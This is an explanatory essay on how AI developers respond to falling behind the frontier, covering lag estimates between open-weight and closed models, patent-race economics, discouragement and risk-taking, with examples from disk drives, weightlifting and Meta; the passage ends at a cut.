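# How AI developers behave once they fall behind the frontier

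## What counts as being behind, and how far behind AI developers are

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that train general-purpose artificial intelligence models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that write code or do office work. A small group of them competes to build the most capable model. During 2026 the lead moved between three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Amazon, Elon Musk's SpaceX, the French company Mistral and Chinese developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mostly trailed them. How a company responds to being behind affects its customers and investors, and may also affect public safety, for instance if it shortens its safety tests to save time.

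### Terms

The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time. Outsiders cannot see all of it, because developers test and use models internally before releasing them. Published measurements therefore cover the public frontier, which counts only released models. A leader is a developer whose best model is at the frontier, and there can be more than one. A trailing developer is one whose best model is clearly less capable than the leader's. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a trailing developer reaching it.

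Most data on lag concern open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access, while developers of open-weight models publish them so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a developer that publishes the weights can no longer monitor use, ban a user or withdraw the model, and that people with the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

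Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or lasting loss of human control, caused by misuse or by AI acting against its developers' intentions. The lag is especially relevant to misuse. AISI treats it as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards.

### Measuring the gap in points and in time

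A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The gap between two developers' models on the same benchmark can be measured as the difference in their scores on a given day, or as the time since the leader first reached the trailing developer's current score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the time gap as D − T, where D is the release date of the trailing model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high.

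In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) applied this method to recent models, using scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models. The index uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. Models released years apart can then be compared on one scale, even if they never took the same tests.

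Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi.

Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days before Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. Ergo was 45 points below the leader, about one and a half times Kimi's gap, but its lag in days on 3 December was nearly twice Kimi's. The frontier advances in jumps, so a given gap in points does not correspond to a fixed number of days.

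The Kimi example also shows that a model's lag is smallest on release day and grows by a day each day until the developer releases something better. D − T measures how long ago the leader was at Kimi's current level, but not how long Moonshot will need to reach 368.

### Other estimates

The research group Epoch AI averaged the lag between open-weight and closed models over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, so its figure includes the waiting time between releases. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times and recalculated all the scores. It counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months, or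 8 points on Epoch's own index, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag is six months. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points.

Epoch's 5% test is also a workable standard for "clearly less capable" in the definition of a trailing developer. A difference of a point or two should not count, because it is well within measurement error.

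Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a different kind of data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The research organisation METR rates models by the length of the tasks they complete successfully half the time, measured by how long those tasks take humans. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model handles tasks 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as long as those the best open model can. When Mozilla announced the report's first edition, it described the performance gap as "just 3%". A small percentage and a lag of several months can describe much the same situation, so a reader who sees only one of them may be misled.

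Estimates of how far behind a model is depend on the test. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and yaroslavvb put the model 3.4 months behind on a general index. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December 2025. AISI found it four months behind on short hacking tasks and a little under seven months behind on long simulated attacks against a corporate network, but considers the second result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Most of these results fall within a range of two to seven months, and a more precise estimate would be hard to defend.

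It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and test each era's models on benchmarks from that era. They find that a closed developer jumps ahead at the start of an era, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes. In each era, open models have taken half as long to match the first closed model as they did in the era before. But Epoch's average lag rose slightly. Both findings can be right if followers copy each advance faster while leaders make advances more often.

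Extending a trend line has been a poor way to predict the lag. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag and projected that it would reach zero on the date in the title. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

### Why the figures can mislead

All of these estimates compare released models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reported in August 2026 that the leading laboratories held more capable systems, including some they considered too sensitive to release. A trailing developer's true lag is therefore probably longer than the published one, by an amount nobody outside the leading companies knows. The public frontier can also be ambiguous. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked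 Claude Fable 5 first with 60 points but noted that customers could not use it at the time, and the best model available to them scored 56.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. A trailing developer can then appear to have caught up even if its models are still less capable. Artificial Analysis replaces old tests for this reason, and the replacement alone can change the size of a gap. On the September 2026 version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 48 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 53, a gap of 5 points. On version 5, which has harder tasks, Muse Spark 1.3 scores 37 according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 49 according to a table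 published by Google DeepMind, so the gap is 12 points.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. This is another reason to suspect the published estimates of the lag are too short.

A developer can lead on price while trailing on capability. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports a coding test on which Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74% of runs, but Google's model cost an average of $2.36 per task and Anthropic's cost $11.84. For a customer with that kind of work, Google had the better product. Yet the same model, Google's best at the time, ranked only tenth on the Intelligence Index. A low price per token (the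 unit of text by which developers bill) also doesn't guarantee a low cost per task. Meta charges less than the typical rate per token for Muse Spark 1.3, but Artificial Analysis found that the model generated nearly twice the usual number of tokens, which brought its cost to $2.39 per task.

Whether a model is open-weight does not establish whether its developer is behind. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in the same week of August 2025 that it released the much stronger GPT-5 as a closed model, and Alibaba, which trails, keeps its Qwen3-Max closed. The open-weight lag is a useful stand-in for the position of trailing developers because its data are public, but it does not measure any one company's position.

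### Three kinds of trailing developer

Some trailing developers have lost a lead, and Google, the clearest case, has done so more than once. Analysts described it as behind for three years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022 (Bergen and Purnell, 2025, *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’*). Within that period, in June 2025, Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025) placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the frontier, level with OpenAI's o3. By September 2026 Google was well behind again. A company of this kind has the staff, money and infrastructure to lead, so its problem is how it uses them. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, blamed Google's decline on a lack of conviction about buying computing power.

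Other developers have never led. Mistral released its Large 4 model in October 2026, and Artificial Analysis named it the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. According to Raschka, it scored 26 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, less than half the score of the best models that month. Meta has never led either, although it has far greater resources than Mistral.

A third group has limited access to chips. American export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced AI processors to China, and the estimates Epoch AI has collected of training compute (the total arithmetic used to train a model) are consistent with a shortage. DeepSeek's V4-Pro of April 2026 took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a seventh of the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and low compute may also reflect thrift or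 skill. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about the same on Epoch's index as Grok 4, which xAI had released half a year earlier after training it with an estimated 86 times as much compute. Scarce chips make it harder to advance the frontier, but they seem to be less of an obstacle to matching earlier frontier models.

The groups overlap, since Google also reported a shortage of computing power in 2026. The distinction still helps predict behaviour, because more spending can help a company that has misdirected its resources but does much less for one that cannot buy the chips.

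### Google and Meta in late 2026

Google was a trailing developer in early September 2026 by any reasonable reading of the definition. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX, Moonshot and Z.ai, in that order. Google had still not released the flagship it had promised for June, and Shao reports that it had discarded candidates for that model because they improved too little on the smaller models.

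Gemini 4 Argon brought Google back into the top three on 30 September, and on 28 October Artificial Analysis (2026) put Gemini 4 Carbon in first place. Google DeepMind lists Carbon at 59, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. In mid-November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place, and a day later Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 4 Neon had made a small gain over Carbon. On the separate Progress Index, Raschka found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead on 3 December. Companies that trade places within weeks are better described as joint leaders. Google had gone from seventh to first in 54 days, so "trailing" should be read as a company's position on a given date rather than a lasting trait.

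Meta is harder to place. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reported in April that Meta's first model in a year scored behind only the best from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In August a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind in performance and development. It ranked third among laboratories in early September, partly because Google had slipped, but the harder tests of version 5 later showed a wide gap. On 12 October, after heavy spending on staff and data centres, Meta launched Muse Wonder. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) quotes its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, calling the new models "true frontier models". Meta chose the supporting benchmarks itself, and Fried noted that independent tests were still to come. Google then took first place on the Intelligence Index in late October, and OpenAI took second in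 mid-November. Meta was therefore a trailing developer in September and probably remained one in December, though much closer to the frontier than Mistral.

A developer that is behind can give up, spend less, try a riskier project, cut safety work, copy the leader or publish its model weights. It can also specialise, merge, sell itself, lobby, sue or call for the whole industry to slow down.

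## When a trailing competitor gives up

Economists call it discouragement when a competitor spends less, or stops competing, because it is too far behind to expect to win. Its spending can fall so far that it no longer threatens the leader. Much of the theory comes from models of patent races, in which rival firms pay for research, the first to make a discovery takes the prize, and the others get nothing or a smaller reward.

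A firm that finishes a patent race a day late can lose everything it spent, whereas in most markets a firm with a slightly worse product just sells slightly less of it. Each firm in a patent race therefore has to weigh the cost of carrying on against its chance of finishing first.

The earliest models of R&D races could not represent a competitor giving up because it was behind, since no firm in them could fall behind. Ulrich Doraszelski explains in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003) that past research in those models had no effect on the chance of success today. A firm that had worked for ten years was in the same position as one that had just started. Later models let progress carry over, often by dividing the project into steps.

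### A worked example

Two firms compete for a prize worth V. While a firm pays for research, it achieves successes at random times, at the same average rate as its rival. The leader needs one more success to win and the follower needs two. K is what a firm spends on research during the average wait for one success. The firms value future money the same as present money, and a firm that drops out pays nothing more.

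The two firms are equally likely to achieve the next success. The follower wins only if it achieves the next two, so its chance of winning is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

When both firms are working, the next success takes on average half as long as it would take one firm alone, so each firm spends an average of K/2 waiting for it. There is an even chance that the leader achieves that success and wins the race. Otherwise the firms are level, and both pay for a second wait of the same average length. The follower's expected cost is K/2 + 1/2 × K/2 = 3K/4, and its expected profit is V/4 − 3K/4, which is positive only if K is less than a third of V.

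If the follower stays, the leader has the same expected cost as the follower but wins three times out of four, so its expected profit is 3V/4 − 3K/4. If the follower leaves, the leader's expected profit is V − K. Both are positive when K is below V, so the leader stays whatever the follower does. The follower therefore cannot outlast the leader, and it leaves at once when K is between V/3 and V.

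For a prize of $100 million, the expected profits in millions of dollars are:

| Research cost of one average wait (K) | Follower, if it stays | Leader, if the follower stays | Leader alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| 40 | −5 | 45 | 60 |
| 90 | −42.5 | 7.5 | 10 |

Although the two firms are equally good at research and only one success apart, the leader can bear costs three times as high as the follower can. The follower's limit falls quickly as the gap grows. If the follower needs n successes and the leader needs one, the follower stays only if the cost K is below V/(2^n − 1), where V is the prize. The limit is a seventh of the prize when the follower needs three successes and a fifteenth when it needs four.

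A follower that stays may still spend less than the leader. At K = $20 million, one more success would raise the leader's expected profit by $40 million, from $60 million to $100 million, and the follower's by $30 million, from $10 million to $40 million. If the firms were level with one success to go, the next success would be worth $60 million to each. Firms that can vary their spending therefore have the most reason to spend when they are level, and a leader has more reason than a follower. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers likewise found that the leader makes greater efforts than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap narrows.

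### Why a small lead can be decisive

The follower in the example leaves because its chance of winning is too low to justify the cost. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that a follower may do best to leave even if its chance is almost as good as the leader's.

In the basic model, a firm's chance of making the discovery on a given day rises with the time it has spent on research. Both firms work at the same fixed pace, so the one that starts later never catches up in experience, though it could still get lucky and finish first. The prize is large enough for a firm working alone to expect a profit, but if both firms carry on until the discovery, both expect a loss.

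The argument works backwards from a later date. Research loses money at first and becomes worthwhile as a firm gains experience. If both firms carry on, the leader is the first to reach the point where it expects to break even against a rival that never leaves, and from then on it will stay. The follower, which has not reached that point, expects a loss and quits. Just before that date, the leader knows that the follower is about to quit, so it is worth staying a little longer. The same reasoning applies to each earlier moment, back to the start of the race. The follower can foresee this, so it never begins.

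Any head start has this effect, however small. Fudenberg and colleagues call it ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. It depends on several conditions:

- Each firm knows how much experience its rival has.
- Neither firm can bind itself in advance to carry on regardless. A follower that could do so might drive out the leader.
- The leader can make sure of staying ahead until the end.
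- Two firms cannot both make a profit. If they could, both would carry on whatever the other did.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar result for two players racing to a finishing line. Competition affects the winner's behaviour only in the first stage, and often not at all. Who wins depends partly on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A follower with more to gain than the leader may therefore stay in the race while the leader gives up.

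These models predict a short, intense contest followed by a long period in which one firm faces almost no competition. In one version by Fudenberg and colleagues, the leader also slows to a cheaper pace once its rival gives up.

### What keeps followers in the race

Fudenberg and colleagues found that a follower competes if it has a real chance of overtaking the leader to become the favourite, which they call leapfrogging. This can happen when a project needs a preliminary invention before work on the final one can start. A follower that makes the preliminary invention first moves ahead, possibly far enough to drive the old leader out. Depending on the costs and odds, a follower in this model quits at the start, works until a set date and then quits, or carries on unless the leader makes the preliminary invention early enough.

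A lead of one success is worth much less at the beginning of a long race than near the end. In the worked example, the follower wins a quarter of the time. If the leader instead needed ten successes and the follower eleven, the follower would win about 41% of the time, provided neither dropped out.

Secrecy can also make leapfrogging possible. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a race in which each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. In each period a firm can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. A follower one step behind can catch up if the leader takes a single step, so it sometimes tries, and the leader sometimes takes two steps to stop it. A follower two steps behind cannot catch up before the leader notices and responds, so it drops out. As the delay shrinks, so does the lead a follower can make up unseen, until any lead is decisive.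 A larger prize encourages a follower one step behind but makes no difference to one two steps behind.

Doraszelski found a reason for a follower to spend more on research than the leader. In his model, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends on its current research and on its stock of knowledge from earlier research, which shrinks as staff leave and skills fade. A leader with a large stock can cut back and still have a good chance of success, while a follower with a small stock has to rely on new research.

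Doraszelski solved the model numerically for 1,458 combinations of assumptions, and set aside a few per cent because of numerical errors. In half of the combinations, each extra unit of knowledge added the same amount to the chance of discovery, and the follower always outspent the leader. In the other half, each unit added more than the last, and the follower outspent the leader at every position in only 13% of cases. With increasing returns, a follower may hold back until it has built up enough knowledge.

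A follower can outspend the leader and still be likely to lose. Doraszelski simulated a race in which the leader began with one and a half times the long-run level of knowledge and the follower began with none. The follower outspent the leader throughout and narrowed the gap, but its chance of winning was only about 28%.

Doraszelski's result also depends partly on the model's cost assumptions. The first small amount of research costs almost nothing, so even a distant follower has a reason to do some. In the basic model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm must either pay the full rate or leave. Discouraged firms are therefore more likely to leave when research has a high minimum cost, and more likely to cut their budgets when it does not.

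Income for second place can keep a follower in the race or lead it to leave. In the worked example with K at $40 million, the follower expects to lose $5 million and leaves. If the loser received $10 million for staying to the end, the follower would collect it three times out of four, expect a profit of $2.5 million and stay. But if it could collect the $10 million even after leaving, for instance by imitating the finished invention, it would do $7.5 million better by leaving. Losers in Doraszelski's model earn money by imitation, and research effort falls as that income rises. When the loser earns as much as the winner, the race becomes a waiting game in which each firm would prefer the other to pay for the discovery.

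### Evidence from disk drives

Hard disk drives are a good test case because makers competed for decades on measurable qualities such as storage capacity. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader in this industry innovated more. Lerner controlled for technological opportunity, limits on financing and the turnover of firms. The effect was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and at times when many new firms were entering. Rivalry between particular firms may matter less in those conditions, so the weaker effect is some evidence that rivalry caused the pattern.

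A likely explanation is that the leader already earns money from the product an innovation would replace. Wu (2011) sets out the argument in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A newcomer counts the whole profit from a new product as a gain, while an established monopolist counts only the increase over what it already earns.

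In *Differentiation, Variation and Selection*, Carroll, McKendrick and colleagues compared disk-drive makers worldwide from 1965 to 1998 by how much data they could fit on a given area of disk. Firms that led in one year were less likely to innovate in the next than those right behind them. Firms further back disappeared more slowly than winner-take-all models predict. The researchers found that a partly random growth process, which favoured leaders only on average, fitted the history well.

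Wu's own data, from 2005 to 2010, suggest the opposite. Wu divided firms by whether the capacity of their largest drive in the previous quarter was above or below the median. Firms above the median raised their maximum desktop drive capacity by an average of 124 gigabytes a quarter, compared with 99 for firms below it. For 2.5-inch notebook drives, the averages were 76 and 40. The desktop results varied so widely that chance could explain the difference, but firms above the median improved more in all seven markets Wu examined.

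The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Lerner asked whether firms innovated, while Wu measured gains in gigabytes, so the same percentage improvement counted for more at a firm that already made larger drives. The industry was also shrinking by Wu's time, from ten makers in 2000 to three in 2011, and industry experts told Wu that the firms that left had been technological laggards. A trailing firm can work harder than the leader and still leave the industry. Firms that leave also drop out of the data, which can make followers in general look more determined than they are, although Lerner's control for turnover should reduce this problem.

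### Laboratory races

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher sets the prize and the costs and can see every decision. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) had participants play the race that Harris and Vickers described in 1987. The race had several stages, progress was uncertain, and players could change their investment during the race.

Most of the predictions about the gap between players failed. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps followers who were far behind, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players did invest more near the end, as the theory predicts, but this may be because investment rose with progress in general, as Zizzo also found. In the 2001 working paper version, Zizzo concluded that the evidence brought "only limited support to the theory".

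An experiment with more predictable progress produced results closer to the theory. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) bases its experiment on the delayed-information race of Fudenberg and colleagues. Kassab and Xie ran eight sessions of ten races each, pairing participants randomly and anonymously. In every round, players chose to advance zero, one or two steps, and two steps cost more than three times as much as one. If both players invested, each gained an extra step, to represent learning from a rival's research.

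Players who were level made the most effort on average, leaders made less, and followers made the least. Players who started behind won less often. Play moved closer to the theoretical prediction in the second half of the sessions. Players also invested more after a round in which they gained the extra step, so learning from rivals may help keep a competitor in the race.

The contrast between the two experiments fits the view that followers are more likely to give up when progress is predictable than when it is uncertain. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

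### How well the assumptions fit AI

AI development has no obvious finishing line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, suggest in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that it may be a perpetual race in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of each other. They consider it speculative that progress could become fast enough to create a definite end point. A developer that believes in such an end point may still behave as if there were a single prize for reaching it first.

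Competition in 2026 looks more like a perpetual race, with companies replacing their best models within months and Google regaining a lead it had lost. A developer that loses one round can compete in the next, so a small lead is unlikely to drive out a well-funded rival. But a small lead may still grow into a large one. Askell and colleagues cite an experimental study by Breitmoser and others as evidence that perpetual races tend to produce one dominant leader.

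Several AI developers earn revenue at the same time, and a trailing one can still win customers on price. This weakens the case for ε-preemption, which requires that two firms cannot both make a profit. But developers also have to recover the cost of their research, so revenue alone does not show that they can both profit. Price competition can also reduce the reward for catching up. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018) in which stronger product competition raised research spending by firms that were level with their rivals and lowered it among firms that were behind.

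Most of the income a developer earns in second place depends on having a competitive model to sell, which gives it a reason to keep training. Open-weight models make it easier to quit, because a company that stops training its own models can build products on those that others publish.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model AI development as a race in which firms earn profits continuously and research can endanger everyone. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. In both of the main patterns of behaviour they study, a trailing firm develops at full speed until it catches up. But development in the model has no direct cost, so a trailing firm never has a financial reason to quit. Real developers have to pay for chips and staff, and that expense is their main reason to consider quitting.

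Progress in AI is only partly visible and not very predictable. Developers keep their strongest models private for a time, so a follower can catch up without its rivals noticing. The same secrecy may lead a follower to underestimate how far behind it is and keep competing longer than it would with full information.

The worked example assumes that both firms pay the same for each success. In AI, matching a rival's model can be much cheaper than reaching that level first, partly because followers can copy. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, appears to have needed far less training compute than Grok 4, which it roughly matched. This makes it easier to stay close behind the leader, but overtaking the leader still requires research that nobody else has done.

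Together, the models and tests suggest that a developer is most likely to give up if it is far behind, has little money of its own and would earn little by catching up. Mistral is closer to that description than Meta, which can pay for several failed attempts. A developer that gives up can turn to a narrower product or sell itself instead of closing. The models can't predict how many months behind is too many, because their "steps" have no fixed length in time and a four-month lag could be one step or three.

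## When a trailing competitor gambles

A competitor too far behind to win by steady work can still gamble on catching up by choosing a project with a wider range of possible results. The decision between such a project and a more predictable one is called a variance choice.

Spending more differs from gambling because a company that hires more researchers or buys more chips can raise its expected results without making them less predictable. Cutting safety work differs from a research gamble because the danger falls partly on rivals and the public, while a failed research gamble may harm only the company that took it.

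Suppose a leader will finish a contest with 10 points. A follower has 4 points and time for one more project. A safe project would add 5 points for certain, so the follower would lose 10 to 9. A risky project has a one-in-four chance of adding 8 points and otherwise adds 2. Its average gain is 1/4 × 8 + 3/4 × 2 = 3.5 points, which is less than the safe project's 5. But it gives the follower a one-in-four chance of finishing with 12 points and winning.

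If only winning matters, the risky project's low average gain is irrelevant. Even if the project added nothing when it failed, cutting its average gain to 2 points, the follower should still choose it. A follower with more money might not need to gamble. If extra spending raised the safe project's gain to 7 points, the follower would finish with 11 and win every time.

Gambling is less attractive if the loser's points are also worth something. Suppose each point earns $1 million and first place earns a bonus. The follower expects $9 million from the safe project, and $7.5 million plus a quarter of the bonus from the risky one. It should gamble only if the bonus is above $6 million. AI developers with second-best models still earn revenue, so they have less reason to gamble than firms in a winner-take-all race.

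### When the leader prefers the safe project

Now suppose the leader has 10 points, the follower has 5, and both can choose between the same two projects. The leader is certain to win with the safe project, which takes it to 15 points, because the follower cannot get past 13. If both gambled, the leader would finish with only 12 points three times out of four and the follower would reach 13 a quarter of the time, so the leader would lose 3 times in 16.

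When the lead is smaller, each competitor's best choice depends on what the other does. A follower that starts with 8 points can gamble and reach 16 a quarter of the time, which beats a leader that plays safe. The leader could reduce its chance of losing from 4/16 to 3/16 by gambling too. But if the leader gambles, the follower can play safe, finish with 13 points and win three times out of four.

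*R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader of a race with no fixed end chooses the safe technology and the follower chooses the risky one. *Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) models two players who can change how widely their results vary but not the average. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Profits in the model have upper and lower limits, so a player far ahead has little more to gain and a player far behind has little more to lose. The working paper version (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) also gives a condition under which both players take risks while close together and one soon becomes dominant.

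The chance to gamble can keep a follower in a race it would otherwise leave. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two competitors who pay a running cost to stay in a race. Each can advance at a steady pace or make a risky move, and only the one in front at a given moment can make the winning discovery. The follower quits if the gap is too large, and otherwise takes the risky move, however poor its average return. It will tolerate a larger gap if the prize is larger relative to the running cost, or if the risky move has a better average return. Without a risky move, it would quit if it were even slightly behind, as in the patent races modelled by Fudenberg and colleagues.

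In Liu's model, the leader takes a risky move only if its average return is better than that of the safe one. If the return is only somewhat better, the leader plays safe while its lead is small but gambles when its lead is so large that the follower is close to quitting, because a lucky result would end the contest and an unlucky one would still leave the leader well ahead.

### Evidence from weightlifting

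Researchers can rarely see how much risk a competitor meant to take, because they observe only the result. Weightlifting is an exception, since athletes announce each weight before they attempt it. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses records of 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete gets three attempts at each of two lifts, and the best successful attempt at each counts towards the final score. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the athlete lifts it, but the attempt is more likely to fail.

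Genakos and Pagliero compared each athlete's choices at different ranks within the same competition. Risk-taking rose from first to sixth place and then declined. From about seventeenth place down, it did not differ significantly from the leader's. An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kilograms more than the same athlete would have in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. That estimate accounts for the effect of earlier attempts on rank. In simpler estimates, the difference was 0.7 to 0.9 kilograms, and risk-taking still peaked at sixth place.

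Genakos and Pagliero's explanation is that athletes further down the ranking are less likely to catch up, so they have less to gain from a gamble. The simpler estimates support this, since the largest differences in risk-taking between neighbouring ranks were between first and second, and between third and fourth, where the medals stop. Leaders were also less likely to complete their lifts. An athlete was at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight when in sixth place than when in first, which they attribute to pressure at the top.

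Trailing competitors do not always take more risks. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examined professional teams in a two-stage contest and did not find the extra risk-taking that theory predicts from teams that are behind. Even in weightlifting, trailing competitors gamble only when they are close enough for a good result to change their position.

### Companies below target and companies under threat

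Managers decide differently from the competitors in these models. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, found that managers pay little attention to probability estimates and a great deal to whether they are meeting important targets. Managers also distinguish sharply between gambling and taking risks, which they accept as part of the job.

March and Shapira later proposed that managers focus on one of two reference points, a target or the point at which the company would fail. As performance falls further below the target, managers who focus on the target take more risk, while those who focus on survival take less. This fits an earlier study by Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, which covered 224 managers. When returns were below target but losses could not ruin them, 71% of the managers preferred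 risk. The researchers then introduced ruinous losses for 75 of the managers, and 64% of that group switched to avoiding risk.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued instead that an organisation whose vital interests are under threat takes in less information, concentrates control at the top and falls back on what it already knows how to do. They based this "threat rigidity" thesis on a review of earlier research rather than new data. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the work that followed and concluded that researchers still need to establish which threats cause rigidity and in what circumstances.

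Firm size may explain part of the disagreement. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, studied 11 publicly traded Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, measuring risk by factory expansion. When performance fell below target, small firms took less risk, while large firms took the same amount or more. Audia and Greve argue that a large firm can survive more bad years, so its managers see poor performance as a gap to close rather than a step towards failure.

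Factory expansion is an imperfect measure of gambling because it is also a way of spending more. If the result carries over to AI, however, a rich developer such as Meta is more likely than a small one to respond to a setback with a bold project. It also has less need to gamble, because it can try to close the gap by spending.

If customers' needs or the technology have changed, a company that repeats what worked before may be taking a greater risk than one that gambles.

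### Meta after Llama 4

Meta had a strong position in open-weight models until it released Llama 4 in April 2025. In *Meta’s Complicated AI Context*, Siegler (2026) called that model "an unmitigated disaster" and argued that rivals had outflanked Meta with mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of a model processes each piece of text.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then rebuilt the AI effort. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the work, Axios reported. Meta abandoned the Llama line and spent billions more on researchers and computing power. The new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, trained its Muse Wonder models of October 2026 in the company's gigawatt-scale Prometheus data centre, according to Fried.

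Most of this was greater effort, since Meta was using the same inputs as the leaders, chips and experienced researchers, to build the same kind of product. Schivardi and Schneider (2008) point out that matching a rival's design, even an unproven one, can reduce risk because it limits how far ahead the rival can get. Their argument concerns established firms with a large market share to protect, which Meta did not have in AI models, but the point about matching still applies.

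Meta's reorganisation was closer to a gamble. It put a new group under an outsider and went about a year without a major new model, when it could have kept its team and improved Llama step by step. If the group had failed, Meta would have lost that year as well as the money, though its advertising business would have survived.

Meta has since moved much closer to the frontier, but bad gambles sometimes succeed, so one success is weak evidence about its odds in 2025. It is also hard to separate the effects of the new team from those of the extra computing power.

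### Laboratories founded on an unproven idea

A new laboratory can bet on a research direction that the leading developers have neglected, such as an alternative to the large language model. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) explains why a follower might do this even if the direction is less promising. In the paper's model, each firm has a fixed research budget and chooses between two paths. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, so a follower can catch up only by taking a different one.

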